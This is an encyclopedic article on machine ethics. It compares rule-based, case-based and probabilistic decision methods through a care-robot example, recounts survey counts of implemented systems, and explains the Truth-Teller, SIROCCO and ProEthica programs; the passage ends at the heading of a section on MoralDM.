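# Case-based and probabilistic reasoning in machine ethics, and why logic has been used more

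## Rules, cases and probabilities: three ways a machine can reason about right and wrong

Machine ethics is the field that builds systems which take moral considerations into account when they decide or advise. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and its products include programs that advise nurses about a patient's refusal of treatment, planners for unmanned aircraft and control software for household robots. An autopilot falls outside the field, even though it protects passengers, because its safety comes from reliable engineering and its program contains no moral reasons. The philosopher James Moor called such a machine an implicit ethical agent, and used the term explicit ethical agent for a machine that has moral knowledge in its program and uses it to decide. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of systems built or specified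 by then, adopts Moor's distinction and includes only systems that are explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, describe researchers in the neighbouring field of AI alignment as trying to make AI behave the way people intend, and machine ethicists as trying to build ethical theories into it.

An explicit ethical agent needs a procedure for getting from its moral knowledge to a verdict. Most published systems use logic, a few compare the situation with past cases, and a few calculate with probabilities. The differences are easiest to see when all three techniques are applied to the same decision.

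Suppose a care robot looks after a frail patient who lives alone. At nine in the evening the patient asks not to be disturbed until morning. At eleven the robot's microphone picks up a thud from the bedroom, and its sound-recognition software reports a fall. The software sometimes mistakes other noises, such as a heavy book sliding off the bed, for a fall. Should the robot go in?

### Deciding by a rule

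A logic-based method states moral principles as formal rules and derives verdicts from them. For the thud in the bedroom, a designer might write these:

- If the patient has asked not to be disturbed, do not enter the bedroom.
- If the patient has fallen, enter and help.
- If both rules apply, the duty to help prevails.

The program keeps a list of facts. At nine o'clock it adds the patient's request and derives a prohibition on entering. If it later adds the fact that the patient has fallen, the duty to help comes into force and the program withdraws the prohibition. Classical deductive logic does not allow this withdrawal, because a new fact can never remove an old conclusion. Designers who want to allow it use non-monotonic logic, in which conclusions can be revised when new information arrives. Many also use deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

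This approach is attractive because anyone who asks why the robot went in can find the answer in the derivation. A designer can also use a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system to confirm that none violates a given specification. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a common way to put rules into a working robot, which is to add a governor that receives every plan before the robot acts on it and allows only those that break no rule.

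The robot in this example has only an alarm from unreliable software to indicate that the patient has fallen. If the designer treats every alarm as a fall, the robot will sometimes intrude on a patient who has only dropped a book. If the designer requires confirmation first, the robot will sometimes wait outside while the patient lies on the floor. The designer could add a rule for "possible falls", but would have to specify how likely a fall must be for the rule to apply. Each choice settles in advance how much risk justifies an intrusion, without stating that trade-off in numbers.

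This way of working is closest to deontology, the moral theory that an action is right if it follows the moral rules or duties that apply. A deontologist can think the robot was right to stay out even if the night ended badly, provided it kept to its duties as they stood. But duties can conflict, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a strict rule also needs an amendment for every exception, so it may grow very long.

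### Deciding by comparison with earlier cases

Case-based reasoning judges a new situation by finding similar past cases and applying or adapting their verdicts. Suppose the care provider keeps a file of incidents, recording for each one the situation, what the carer did and what an ethics committee later thought of the carer's action. Two entries look relevant to the thud.

In the "crash" case, a resident who was alone had asked to sleep undisturbed. A carer heard a crash, called out, got no answer and went in. The committee approved. In the "visit" case, a resident had asked for privacy while her daughter was with her. A carer heard a bang and walked straight in. The committee said the carer should have waited to see whether anyone called for help.

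Textbooks describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. To retrieve a case, the program compares factors, which are features that count for or against a verdict. A loud noise counts in favour of going in, while a request for quiet counts against it, as does a companion in the room, who could raise the alarm. The program retrieves the crash case because all of that case's factors are also in the present one, whereas the visit case has a companion and the present one does not.

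It then reuses the old verdict, which was to call out and go in if there is no answer. But this patient takes out both hearing aids at night, so silence after a call is weak evidence of anything. The program has to revise the solution, perhaps by flashing the bedside lamp as well as calling. Once the committee has reviewed what happened, the program retains the episode as a new case for later decisions.

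A precedent is a past decision that gives a reason to decide a similar case the same way. Some precedents are binding, and others only carry weight. Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a relevant way. The daughter's presence is a ground for distinguishing the visit case.

People make many of the moral judgments here before the program runs. If nobody had recorded whether the resident was alone, the two old cases would look equally close to the new one, even though they support opposite conclusions. Someone also has to decide which factors to compare, and whether being alone matters more than, say, a history of falls. Using a file of cases means the designer does not have to write a complete set of principles, but someone must still judge what makes two situations alike.

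People reasoned this way about ethics long before computers. Casuistry resolves moral problems by drawing or extending a rule from a particular case and applying it to other cases. It flourished between about 1550 and 1650, especially among the Jesuits, who used it when hearing confessions. Blaise Pascal attacked it in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57 as a way of excusing the rich, and the word has had a bad reputation since. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that the problem was misuse of the method. By then it had returned to medical and business ethics, where principles often conflict.

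Particularism is a more radical view. Its defenders hold that no general principle applies to all situations, so rules are at best rough guides. Whether a feature matters morally, and which way it counts, depends on the other features of the situation. If a patient doesn't answer a call, that is a good reason to enter when the patient hears well, but hardly a reason when the patient's hearing aids are on the nightstand. Tolmeijer and colleagues think case-based methods come closest to making particularism programmable. The match is only approximate, because a casuist can believe in general rules and reach them through cases, whereas a strict particularist would distrust even a fixed list of factors.

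### Deciding by probability

Probabilistic reasoning assigns numerical degrees of belief to facts, outcomes, values or theories and updates them with new evidence. The robot's most obvious uncertainty is whether the patient has fallen.

Let the probability of a fall on an evening like this one be 0.02 before any sound. This is the prior. Let the software raise an alarm on 90% of evenings with a fall (the detection rate) and on 10% of evenings without one (the false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fall once the alarm has sounded:

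P(fall | alarm) = P(alarm | fall) × P(fall) ÷ P(alarm)

The denominator covers both ways in which an alarm can come about, with a fall and without:

P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.098 = 0.116

P(fall | alarm) = 0.018 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 0.16

Many people expect a much higher figure from software that catches nine falls in ten. Counting evenings shows why it is so low. Out of 1,000 such evenings, 20 include a fall, and the software catches 18 of them. It also raises 98 false alarms on the other 980 evenings, so only 18 of the 116 alarms are real.

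A probability of 0.16 does not yet tell the robot what to do. For that it needs a measure of how good or bad each outcome would be. Here is one set of values, invented for the example:

| | The patient has fallen | The patient has not fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Robot enters | −10 (injury, quick help) | −5 (needless intrusion) |
| Robot stays out | −100 (hours on the floor) | 0 (undisturbed night) |

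The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. With the unrounded probability of 0.155:

Enter: 0.155 × (−10) + 0.845 × (−5) ≈ −5.8

Stay out: 0.155 × (−100) + 0.845 × 0 ≈ −15.5

Entering is the better choice, even though the patient is probably fine. With these values, the robot should enter whenever the probability of a fall exceeds about 0.05. Before the thud, the probability was 0.02, so by the same calculation the robot should have stayed out. The patient's request counts in both cases, as the −5 in the table.

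Now suppose a patient finds a needless intrusion four times as bad, at −20. The expected utility of entering falls to about −18.4, so staying out becomes the better choice even though the sound is the same. This sensitivity to the patient's values is a strength, but it becomes a weakness if a programmer guessed those values, because the arithmetic looks just as exact.

The robot can update this probability when it gets new evidence. Suppose it calls through the door and hears nothing. Suppose also that patients who have fallen fail to answer 70% of the time, and that those who have not fallen fail to answer 20% of the time because they are asleep. If those rates hold whether or not the software raised an alarm, applying Bayes' rule again raises the probability of a fall from 0.16 to about 0.39. That is enough to justify going in even for the patient who hates intrusions, whose threshold is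 about 0.18. When a robot has to plan a series of such steps, designers often use a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities.

Choosing whatever has the best expected outcome is the natural method of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. In utilitarianism, its best-known member, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. A designer may also be unsure how much the patient values privacy, or whether consequences are the right thing to count. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, to separate it from uncertainty about facts, such as what has happened in the bedroom. Some of the systems in later sections put numbers on moral uncertainty as well.

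An ethical theory is an account of what makes actions right, while a technique is a way of getting a machine to a verdict. Actual systems do not consistently pair logic with deontology, cases with particularism, and probability with consequentialism. Programmers have written utilitarian principles in formal logic. Tolmeijer and colleagues found case-based reasoning in four systems, but they class only one, Truth-Teller, as particularist. They class another as deontological, another as consequentialist, and the last as a mixture of the two. The rest of this section is about techniques.

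### How often researchers use each technique

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for papers that combined "implementation" with "machine ethics" or one of several related terms. Of the 706 results, 37 met the criteria for inclusion. The team then followed up related work, and other papers by the same first authors, until they found nothing new. This brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines, and they report that case-based and probabilistic reasoning were the least popular techniques.

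Their classification table has 50 entries, because one paper presents two programs that they list separately. A recount of those entries gives the following.

| Technique | Used alone | Used with another technique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and rules | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Optimization | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Learning | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Probabilistic reasoning | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Case-based reasoning | 3 | 1 | 4 |

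The totals add up to more than 50 because 16 systems combine techniques. "Optimization" means scoring every action with a formula and picking the best. The total for logic would be 34 if it included one system that learns from human choices using inductive logic, a method the survey lists under both logic and learning.

About two-thirds of the systems use logic, a tenth use probabilities and slightly fewer use cases. The four case-based systems date from 1994, 2003 and 2008 (two of them). The probabilistic ones date from 2005 to 2017, but only the earliest, a proposal for a household robot named Utilibot, relies on probabilistic reasoning alone.

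The pattern depends partly on how Tolmeijer and colleagues classified the systems. They put Jeremy, an early utilitarian adviser, under optimization, although it calculates expected utility. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational Machine Ethics* that Jeremy's user enters a rough estimate of how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, and how likely that is. Tolmeijer and colleagues put a system by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman under learning, although its core is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent must infer the state of the world from incomplete observations. Two more systems, classified under logic and rules, reason about uncertainty or use expected utilities. Counting all four as probabilistic would raise the total in that category from five to nine.

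It is equally unclear which systems count as case-based reasoning. Two programs by Susan and Michael Anderson and their colleagues extract general principles from cases that experts have already decided, and the survey classifies them under logic and learning. It classifies Marcello Guarini's neural network, which learns to judge new cases from old ones, under learning alone, and Bart Verheij's model of argument, which is inspired by case law, under deductive logic. All of these use past or typical cases in some way, though none follows the cycle of retrieval and reuse. Including these four would bring the total to eight. However, one of the original four, by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, may not belong, because the survey's summary describes a model of actions and the values that their consequences serve, without any collection of earlier decisions.

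The label "logic" is also broad. Only 16 of the 33 systems use a specific logic, such as deontic or non-monotonic logic. In the other 17, the logical part is a rule-based system or an organized store of knowledge. If only the 16 with a specific logic count, and the other two categories are counted as broadly as possible, logic still leads by 16 to nine and eight, a far smaller lead than 33 to five and four. But that definition of logic seems too narrow for this question, because a designer who writes "if the patient has fallen, enter" has chosen rules over cases and probabilities, whatever notation the rule is in.

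How the surveyors selected papers also matters, though the effect is harder to judge. They included only systems with explicit ethical theories programmed directly into the machine, and they excluded models of human moral judgment that lacked an implementable description. A search for "machine ethics" could also easily miss papers from psychology or from research on AI and law. Case-based and probabilistic reasoning are both common in those fields, so the selection probably left out some work that uses them.

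Another restriction had the opposite effect, making logic look less dominant than a count of papers would have. When an author had described similar systems in several publications, the survey kept only the most comprehensive paper. For example, it cites together seven papers by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, who have worked for years on moral reasoning in logic programs. Its table includes only one of those papers, plus a related system they worked on with a colleague.

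Simple mistakes in classification are unlikely to change the overall pattern. The team sent the draft to 45 system authors, heard back from 18, and then changed how it had classified six features in four papers.

The survey by Zhong and colleagues, from five years later, offers a partial check. They do not try to be exhaustive, and they list most works only under what they see as the main contribution. Their table of decision methods has 25 entries under logic and two under case-based reasoning, Truth-Teller and its successor SIROCCO, the same programs from 1994 and 2003. It has no heading for probabilistic reasoning, but probability is present in systems listed under other headings. Jeremy appears under utility-based methods, and the system by Abel and colleagues appears under reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Utilibot is missing from the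 table and appears only in a separate list of works that draw on utilitarian theory.

The two surveys disagree about how to classify case-based reasoning. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention it beside logic as a typical top-down method, one that applies knowledge people already have. Zhong and colleagues place it among bottom-up methods, which work from examples. Both descriptions fit the care provider's file, since the committee's verdicts are existing human knowledge and also a set of examples. The surveys' totals for top-down and bottom-up systems may therefore not be directly comparable.

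Later reviews do not provide a straightforward update of the 2020 count. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) covers a single technique and describes the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues as the only previous systematic review of machine ethics. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) is an updated survey of implementations. Vishwanath and Slavkovik see an increase in machine learning since the surveys of around 2020, including reinforcement learning and large language models. If logic has become less common, learning has mostly replaced it. Some of that learning is based on Markov decision processes, so probability may be more common in machine ethics than lists of techniques suggest.

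## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: advice from past ethics cases

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are the oldest case-based programs in the surveys of machine ethics. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley developed both at the University of Pittsburgh. Ashley had already modelled how lawyers argue from decided cases, and the two wanted to see whether a program could do something similar with moral problems. Truth-Teller, which they first described in 1994, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short text on their similarities and differences. SIROCCO, which followed a few years later, takes a new problem in engineering ethics and finds rules of professional conduct and past decisions that may be relevant to it. Neither program decides what the person facing the problem should do.

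McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, call practical ethics a weak analytic domain, meaning one in which people must justify their decisions with arguments but can't formally prove which decision is correct. Law is another example, and lawyers cope partly by comparing a new problem with decided cases and hypothetical ones.

In 1988 Carson Strong, one of the medical ethicists who had revived casuistry, set out a procedure for such comparisons. An ethicist using it lists the principles and professional duties that apply, the available courses of action, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each course of action, the ethicist finds a paradigm, a real or imagined case in which that action would be justifiable. Finally, the ethicist judges which paradigm the present case most resembles.

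Truth-Teller covers only part of that last step. It compares two cases that someone has chosen and identifies the respects in which one gives stronger reasons for honesty than the other.

### Turning a story into data

In one of the program's cases, Victor, a young lawyer with his own firm, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a little league coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

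Somebody has to translate each story into a semantic network, a structure of labelled items joined by labelled links, because Truth-Teller cannot read the stories itself. The network lists the actors and their roles. Terry is the truth teller because he chooses whether to tell the truth. The league authority is the truth receiver because it would hear the truth if he told it. Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams are "affected others".

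The network also records how these people are related, using a taxonomy of about 80 relationships, including family, commercial and acquaintance ties. The program groups these under more abstract types such as high-trust, minimal-trust and authority relations. The network then lists the possible actions, which always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it, either lying or keeping silent. Some cases have a third option. For example, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, and he could talk to his father first.

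Finally, the network lists reasons for each action, and says whom each reason benefits. These are the reasons in the two cases:

| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| To tell the truth | Give the client the information a consumer needs (benefits the client) | Show children an example of honesty (all the players) |
| | Disclose professional inexperience (the client) | Uphold the rules of the game (players on other teams) |
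| | Avoid some unknown future harm (the client) | |
| | Earn goodwill that may pay off later (Victor) | |
| To stay silent | Make money (Victor) | Keep a competitive advantage (Terry, Sammie and the team) |
| | Gain professional status (Victor) | Spare Sammie distress (Sammie) |

Victor's story is three sentences long and contains nothing about goodwill, money, status or harm. The person who encoded the story supplied those reasons. The program can compare the reasons it is given but can't identify any that the encoder left out.

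McLaren and Ashley arranged the reasons in a hierarchy based on *Lying*, a book by the philosopher Sissela Bok. Every reason for telling the truth or withholding it falls under one of four general reasons: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Each reason is also classified by how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience is supported by the principle that professionals should do so when somebody is depending on them, but no principle supports his wish for goodwill.

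### Comparing Victor with Terry

The program begins by matching the two networks, which McLaren and Ashley call alignment. It pairs the action "tell the truth" in one case with the same action in the other. Victor and Terry have no identical reasons, so the program looks for matches higher up the hierarchy. It aligns Victor's two reasons about disclosure with Terry's reason about the rules of the game because all three are forms of fairness. Among the reasons for staying silent, it matches Victor's money and status with Terry's competitive advantage as forms of "producing benefit". Terry's wish to show children an example of honesty matches nothing in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

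In the next phase, qualification, the program tags each reason with features that make it weightier or lighter. The two matched reasons about fairness come out like this:

| | Victor: disclose inexperience | Terry: uphold the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trust between the parties | High | Average |
| Duty between the parties | High | Average |
| Criticality of consequences | Average | Average |
| Principle behind it | Yes | Yes |
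| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |

Trust and duty are high for Victor because he is a professional advising a client. A coach does not normally have that kind of relationship with the players on other teams. Criticality is average because the stories contain no comment about critical consequences.

To compare two reasons, the program applies a fixed definition. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if either of these holds:

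- X has higher criticality than Y.
- X is stronger than Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and weaker on none of them.

Victor's reason passes the second test because it leads on trust and duty and ties on the other features. If it had also been selfish, it would have led on two features and trailed on one, and neither reason would have counted as stronger. The definition has no weights, so the designers did not have to choose arbitrary numbers for how much altruism makes up for a lack of trust, but many pairs of reasons are left unranked. The published definition also gives neither test priority, so a reason with graver consequences and a reason that involves more trust could each count as stronger than the other.

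The program compares the two acts of truth-telling in a similar way. Both of Terry's reasons for honesty are supported by principles, but one of Victor's, the hope of goodwill, is not. The program therefore tags honesty as "fully principled" only in Terry's case.

Next, the program chooses what to put in the text, a step McLaren and Ashley call marshaling. The choice depends on which of five types the pair of dilemmas belongs to. Two dilemmas may be comparable because they share reasons on both sides of the question, or because the possible consequences in both are critical. They may share reasons on one side only. They may also be incomparable, either because no reasons for the same action match or because the consequences differ too much in seriousness. The Victor and Terry dilemmas share reasons on both sides, so the text starts with the similarities and then covers the differences. In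 the last phase, interpretation, the program puts the material into English by following a path through a network of sentence types, using a different part of the network for each type of comparison.

The finished text runs to five paragraphs. It introduces the two dilemmas as similar and sets out the shared reasons, fairness on the side of honesty and benefit on the side of silence. Then it gives arguments that each man has the stronger case for telling the truth. Victor has one in his favour, the greater trust and duty between him and his client. Terry has four:

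- He can set an example of honesty for children.
- His reason for silence is weak, since the competitive advantage is probably small.
- His motives for honesty are fully principled.
- Those motives are also purely altruistic, whereas Victor partly hopes to gain from his honesty.

There the text ends. The program doesn't weigh one argument against four, or say whether either man should speak up.

Two of Terry's four points depend on a single item in Victor's network, his hope for goodwill. Had the encoder left it out, Victor's motives would have counted as equally principled and altruistic. So an additional reason to be honest makes Victor's case for honesty look weaker. This makes some sense as a judgment about character, since many people admire honesty less when it is good for business. But Victor's question was whether to tell his client, and a selfish reason to do so doesn't weaken the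 client's claim to know.

The program produces a very different text when it compares the same case with a dilemma about a murderer. Josh meets a man he recognizes from the newspaper, who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The man asks where the third, Judy, lives. She is Josh's neighbour, and Josh must decide whether to tell him. The text begins by stating that a life depends on Josh's answer but not on Victor's. It gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to Judy and the distress to her family, and then lists Victor's much less critical reasons on both sides. Because the program has classed the two dilemmas as incomparable, the text doesn't discuss which man has the stronger case for honesty.

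Truth-Teller's four phases fit particularism only partly, although Tolmeijer and colleagues class the program as particularist. It adapts to context, in that a coach's reason and a lawyer's reason of the same type can carry different weight. But some features always count in the same direction. Altruism and trust, for example, can only strengthen a reason relative to another. A strict particularist would expect exceptions, such as when a con artist has cultivated the trust. The program also depends heavily on rules, even though its material consists of cases. Hand-written heuristics strengthen and weaken the reasons, and a formal definition ranks them.

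### How five ethicists graded the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists, including Strong, to grade Truth-Teller's comparisons of 20 randomly selected pairs of cases, along with two comparisons written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, one each. The graders knew that some texts came from a program and some from people, but not which or how many. McLaren and Ashley asked them to treat the texts like short answers by undergraduates and to ignore clumsy wording unless it damaged the substance. The ethicists graded each text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context.

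In a second test, the ethicists read five comparisons that all involved Victor, each time with a different partner, and graded the five as a set. The average scores were:

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, 2 texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, 5 pairs with Victor, as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

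The human texts scored between 1.5 and 1.9 points higher than the program's comparisons of random pairs. One of the two human texts scored highest on every measure, with 9.0, 8.8 and 8.8. The averages imply that the other scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's comparisons beat it on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging and called the program "somewhat successful", though not as good as people.

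Two texts are a very small sample of human performance. They also concerned different pairs of cases from the program's, so some of the gap may be due to differences in how hard the dilemmas were. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both problems but say a stricter design would have been premature, since they mainly wanted to find out what to improve. The graders may also have recognized the program's texts by their formulaic prose, whatever they had been told.

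The second test is more informative about context. A reader of a single comparison cannot tell whether the program would have written much the same about any other pair. With five comparisons involving Victor, it is easy to see that the text changes depending on the other case. Sensitivity to context rose from the lowest of the three scores to the highest, and McLaren and Ashley attribute the higher marks at least partly to this clearer view of what the program was doing.

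The written comments identified two weaknesses. One, raised by several ethicists, was that the program does not consider "what if" questions. It treats the encoded facts as fixed, whereas a person thinking about Victor would soon wonder whether he could bring in an experienced colleague, or whether the client had chosen him for his low fees. McLaren and Ashley thought that handling such questions would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors.

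The graders also tended to question highly abstract matches. One saw little point in linking professional status to financial gain through "producing benefit". Perhaps the hierarchy needed a more specific category for both, such as selfish career benefits. McLaren and Ashley also considered the more troubling possibility that people who think about dilemmas usually look for exact matches of reasons or principles. Abstract matches would then often add nothing, and the program could produce little useful comparison of two cases with no specific reason in common.

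### SIROCCO and the engineers' ethics board

Truth-Teller's cases contain no decisions. A network includes what Victor could do and why, but not what he did or should have done, so even the closest match doesn't show a user what to decide. For SIROCCO, McLaren and Ashley turned to engineering, a profession that had been deciding ethics cases for decades.

The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a code of ethics and a Board of Ethical Review that interprets it. According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021), the society set up the board in June 1954 because engineers, state societies and chapters kept asking how the code applied in specific circumstances. The first published case, in 1958, concerned questionable actions on a hydroelectric project with World Bank finance. Six new cases were added in 2021, and their topics included gifts, conflicts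 of interest and job qualifications. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, all licensed engineers, and NSPE now counts more than 650 opinions.

A published opinion sets out the facts, the ethical questions they raise, the board's analysis and its conclusions. Anyone can search the collection by subject, keyword, year or section of the code. This works well for an engineer who already knows which section is relevant, but it is harder for someone who has only a troubling set of facts and must work out which sections apply.

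SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) addresses that problem and is intended for engineers and students. A user describes a new case, and the program suggests provisions of the code and earlier opinions that may be relevant.

### Defining a principle by its applications

McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, uses a distinction from logic to explain why one would not simply write rules that specify when each provision applies. An intensional definition states the conditions that a thing must meet. For instance, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. An extensional definition lists the things themselves, in this case 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on.

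McLaren thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define ethical principles intensionally so that a program can apply them by deduction. The principles are abstract and open-textured, meaning that nobody has fixed in advance exactly what their terms cover, while the cases consist of concrete facts. For example, engineers must put public safety first, but this principle doesn't specify how likely an accident has to be before safety is at stake, or whether the six tenants of one building count as the public. A rule in the program could begin "if public safety is at risk", but somebody would still have to decide whether it was.

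When experts justify a conclusion about a case, they often link a principle to particular facts in it. McLaren's central idea is that these links, taken together, define the principle extensionally. McLaren and Ashley (2000) report in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that they formed this hypothesis after examining hundreds of opinions in professional ethics. They call this linking operationalization because it turns an abstract principle into something people can apply.

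An invented example shows how the links might accumulate. Suppose a provision forbids engineers to take on work outside their competence, and the board has applied it in three opinions. In one, a road engineer approved the plans for a chemical plant. In another, a bridge engineer agreed to certify a hospital's electrical system. In the third, an engineer relied on a specialist program whose results she couldn't check. Each opinion also contains other facts, such as the client's tight deadline or the size of the fee, but the board tied the provision only to the engineer's training and the act of approving the work.

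In a new case, a drainage engineer signs a design produced by an AI tool without verifying it. The case description never uses the word "competence", so a program that has only the wording of the provision would have little basis for suggesting it. With the links, the program can match the combination of an approval and a missing skill, and suggest both the provision and the opinion about the specialist software.

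Such a link shows that a provision is relevant, but not whether the engineer violated it. The board might have linked the competence provision to the facts about the specialist software and still concluded that the engineer had acted properly, because she had hired a consultant to check the results. Predicting which provisions are relevant is therefore a more modest task than predicting the verdict.

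### Finding the relevant opinions

McLaren and Ashley (2001) describe SIROCCO as a two-stage retrieval program that uses structural mapping. Programs often split retrieval this way to reduce computation. A quick comparison of the whole collection picks out promising cases, and a slower one examines only those.

Structural mapping is slow because it has to match relations as well as elements. Suppose a client tells an engineer to keep quiet about a cracked beam, and in an old opinion an engineer told a client to do the same. Both cases contain an engineer, a client, a defect and an instruction to stay silent, so they would seem nearly identical if we only counted shared elements. Pairing the engineer with the engineer and the client with the client shows that the instruction runs in opposite directions. This is a large moral difference, because the engineer is under pressure in one case and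 applying it in the other.

Retrieval programs tend to return the best match they can find, even when it is poor. After experiments with SIROCCO, McLaren and Ashley concluded that it should sometimes report that it lacks the knowledge to suggest anything. They added three metarules, which are rules about when to trust the program's results. The metarules use progressively deeper information about how the matching works, and they improved the program's advice overall. Recognizing poor matches matters more in ethics than in a restaurant search, because a user may treat a list of official opinions as authoritative and not notice that none of them fits well.

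McLaren tested the central idea with an ablation experiment, comparing SIROCCO with a version that did not use the experts' links between principles and facts. The complete program was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new case. Since the links were the only intended difference between the two versions, this is good evidence that they carry useful information.

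SIROCCO also outperformed a full-text retrieval program, which searches the wording of the opinions. This result is harder to interpret because people had translated SIROCCO's cases into a formal language beforehand, while the text program worked from ordinary prose. Some of the advantage could have come from the translation. A professional society would still want this comparison before paying anyone to encode its archive. The result dates from 2003, and search programs can now use text embeddings to compare passages by meaning, so SIROCCO may no longer outperform them.

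Decided opinions are convenient for tests like these because an experimenter can give a program the facts, withhold the board's analysis, and see whether the program finds the provisions and earlier cases that the board relied on. A high score means that the program agrees with the board. If the board has consistently overlooked a provision, a program that learns from its opinions what is relevant will tend to overlook it too.

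### The work of encoding cases

Both programs depend on people who can turn prose into formal descriptions. For Truth-Teller, the encoder turned Victor's three sentences into two actors, a professional relationship, two actions and six reasons, each with a beneficiary. The encoder also used hierarchies of reasons and relationships that McLaren and Ashley had to build first.

Engineering cases are more varied than dilemmas about honesty. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes a "limited but expressive" language for representing them in the program and a web tool that helps people encode them consistently.

 

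Consistency matters because two careful readers can describe the same events differently. One might write that a client "told" an engineer to stay silent, and another that the client "asked". If that difference changes which opinions the program retrieves, its advice depends partly on who described the case. The researchers therefore also tested how much small variations in a case's description affected the first stage of retrieval.

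Building and maintaining a collection of encoded cases takes a lot of work. The board keeps publishing opinions, and someone must encode each one before the program can use it. Users must also describe new problems in the program's language, when they may not yet know which facts matter.

Language models can now do much of this work. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) presents a tool for professional ethics committees that builds on McLaren's approach and uses the same board's opinions. A language model reads a case and extracts nine kinds of component, including roles, principles, obligations, actions and events. An ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their definitions, constrains what the model may produce.

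The worked example is a board case about an engineer who used AI in design work. The model went through the text three times and extracted more than 130 items, including 18 principles, 18 obligations and 29 resources such as sections of the code. It also proposed 18 temporal or causal relations, including one from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation. A human reviewer edited five definitions, approved three new classes of concept and adjusted one causal chain. The tool then identified conflicts, such as the one between timely delivery and validation, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

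Making nine interventions is far less work than writing out 130 items, but a reviewer can easily overlook a missing item, even though a wrong one on the screen is easy to correct. Rauch and Weber report what the reviewer changed, but they give no independent encoding of the same case, which would reveal omissions. They also chose a case that the board had already analysed, so the model could find principles and obligations in the board's discussion, whereas a committee with a new case would have only the facts.

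In *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, Rauch (2025) reports that an earlier version of the tool followed professional standards more closely than a language model without it. The paper gives no numbers, and Rauch was still preparing a comparison with expert annotations.

### Why the programs stop short of a verdict

In the four-step cycle of case-based reasoning, SIROCCO automates retrieval and leaves the engineer to reuse and revise what it finds. It could easily have gone further and copied the conclusion of the closest opinion it retrieved. Rauch describes it as a system meant to assist human decisions, not to reach ethical judgments on its own.

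McLaren explains why ethical reasoning is hard to program in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a chapter in a collection on machine ethics. Abstract principles are poorly suited to formal deduction, so logicians' favourite tools, such as first-order logic, do not apply. Philosophers have proposed many theories, from Aristotle's account of virtue to utilitarianism, but they have not agreed on the best one, and each is hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. The beliefs people bring to moral decisions are also varied, only partly understood and often tied to religion.

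Non-monotonic logic does not resolve McLaren's objection. It lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it learns of an exception, but somebody must first decide whether an abstract term covers the facts at all. The care robot's rule about a fallen patient avoids most of this difficulty because "fallen" is fairly concrete, but a rule about the patient's dignity would not. Logic is therefore more promising where designers can state the relevant conditions in concrete terms, and McLaren's remark that it is "not applicable" seems too sweeping for those cases.

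Disagreement about theory is a weaker reason to withhold a verdict, since the engineers' board has no agreed moral theory either and has been reaching conclusions since the 1950s. But its members can notice a fact that nobody recorded and ask whether their answer would change if that fact were different. The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller found that it lacked this ability. McLaren's warning about simplifying assumptions also applies to his own programs. Somebody chose Truth-Teller's four basic reasons and decided that altruism makes a reason stronger, and those choices influence which arguments the user reads.

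Rauch and Weber set a more ambitious goal for ProEthica. They want it to help committees determine whether a professional acted ethically. A person still reviews the analysis and approves the classification of each case before the tool stores it.

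## MoralDM and an elder-care robot: cases combined with rules

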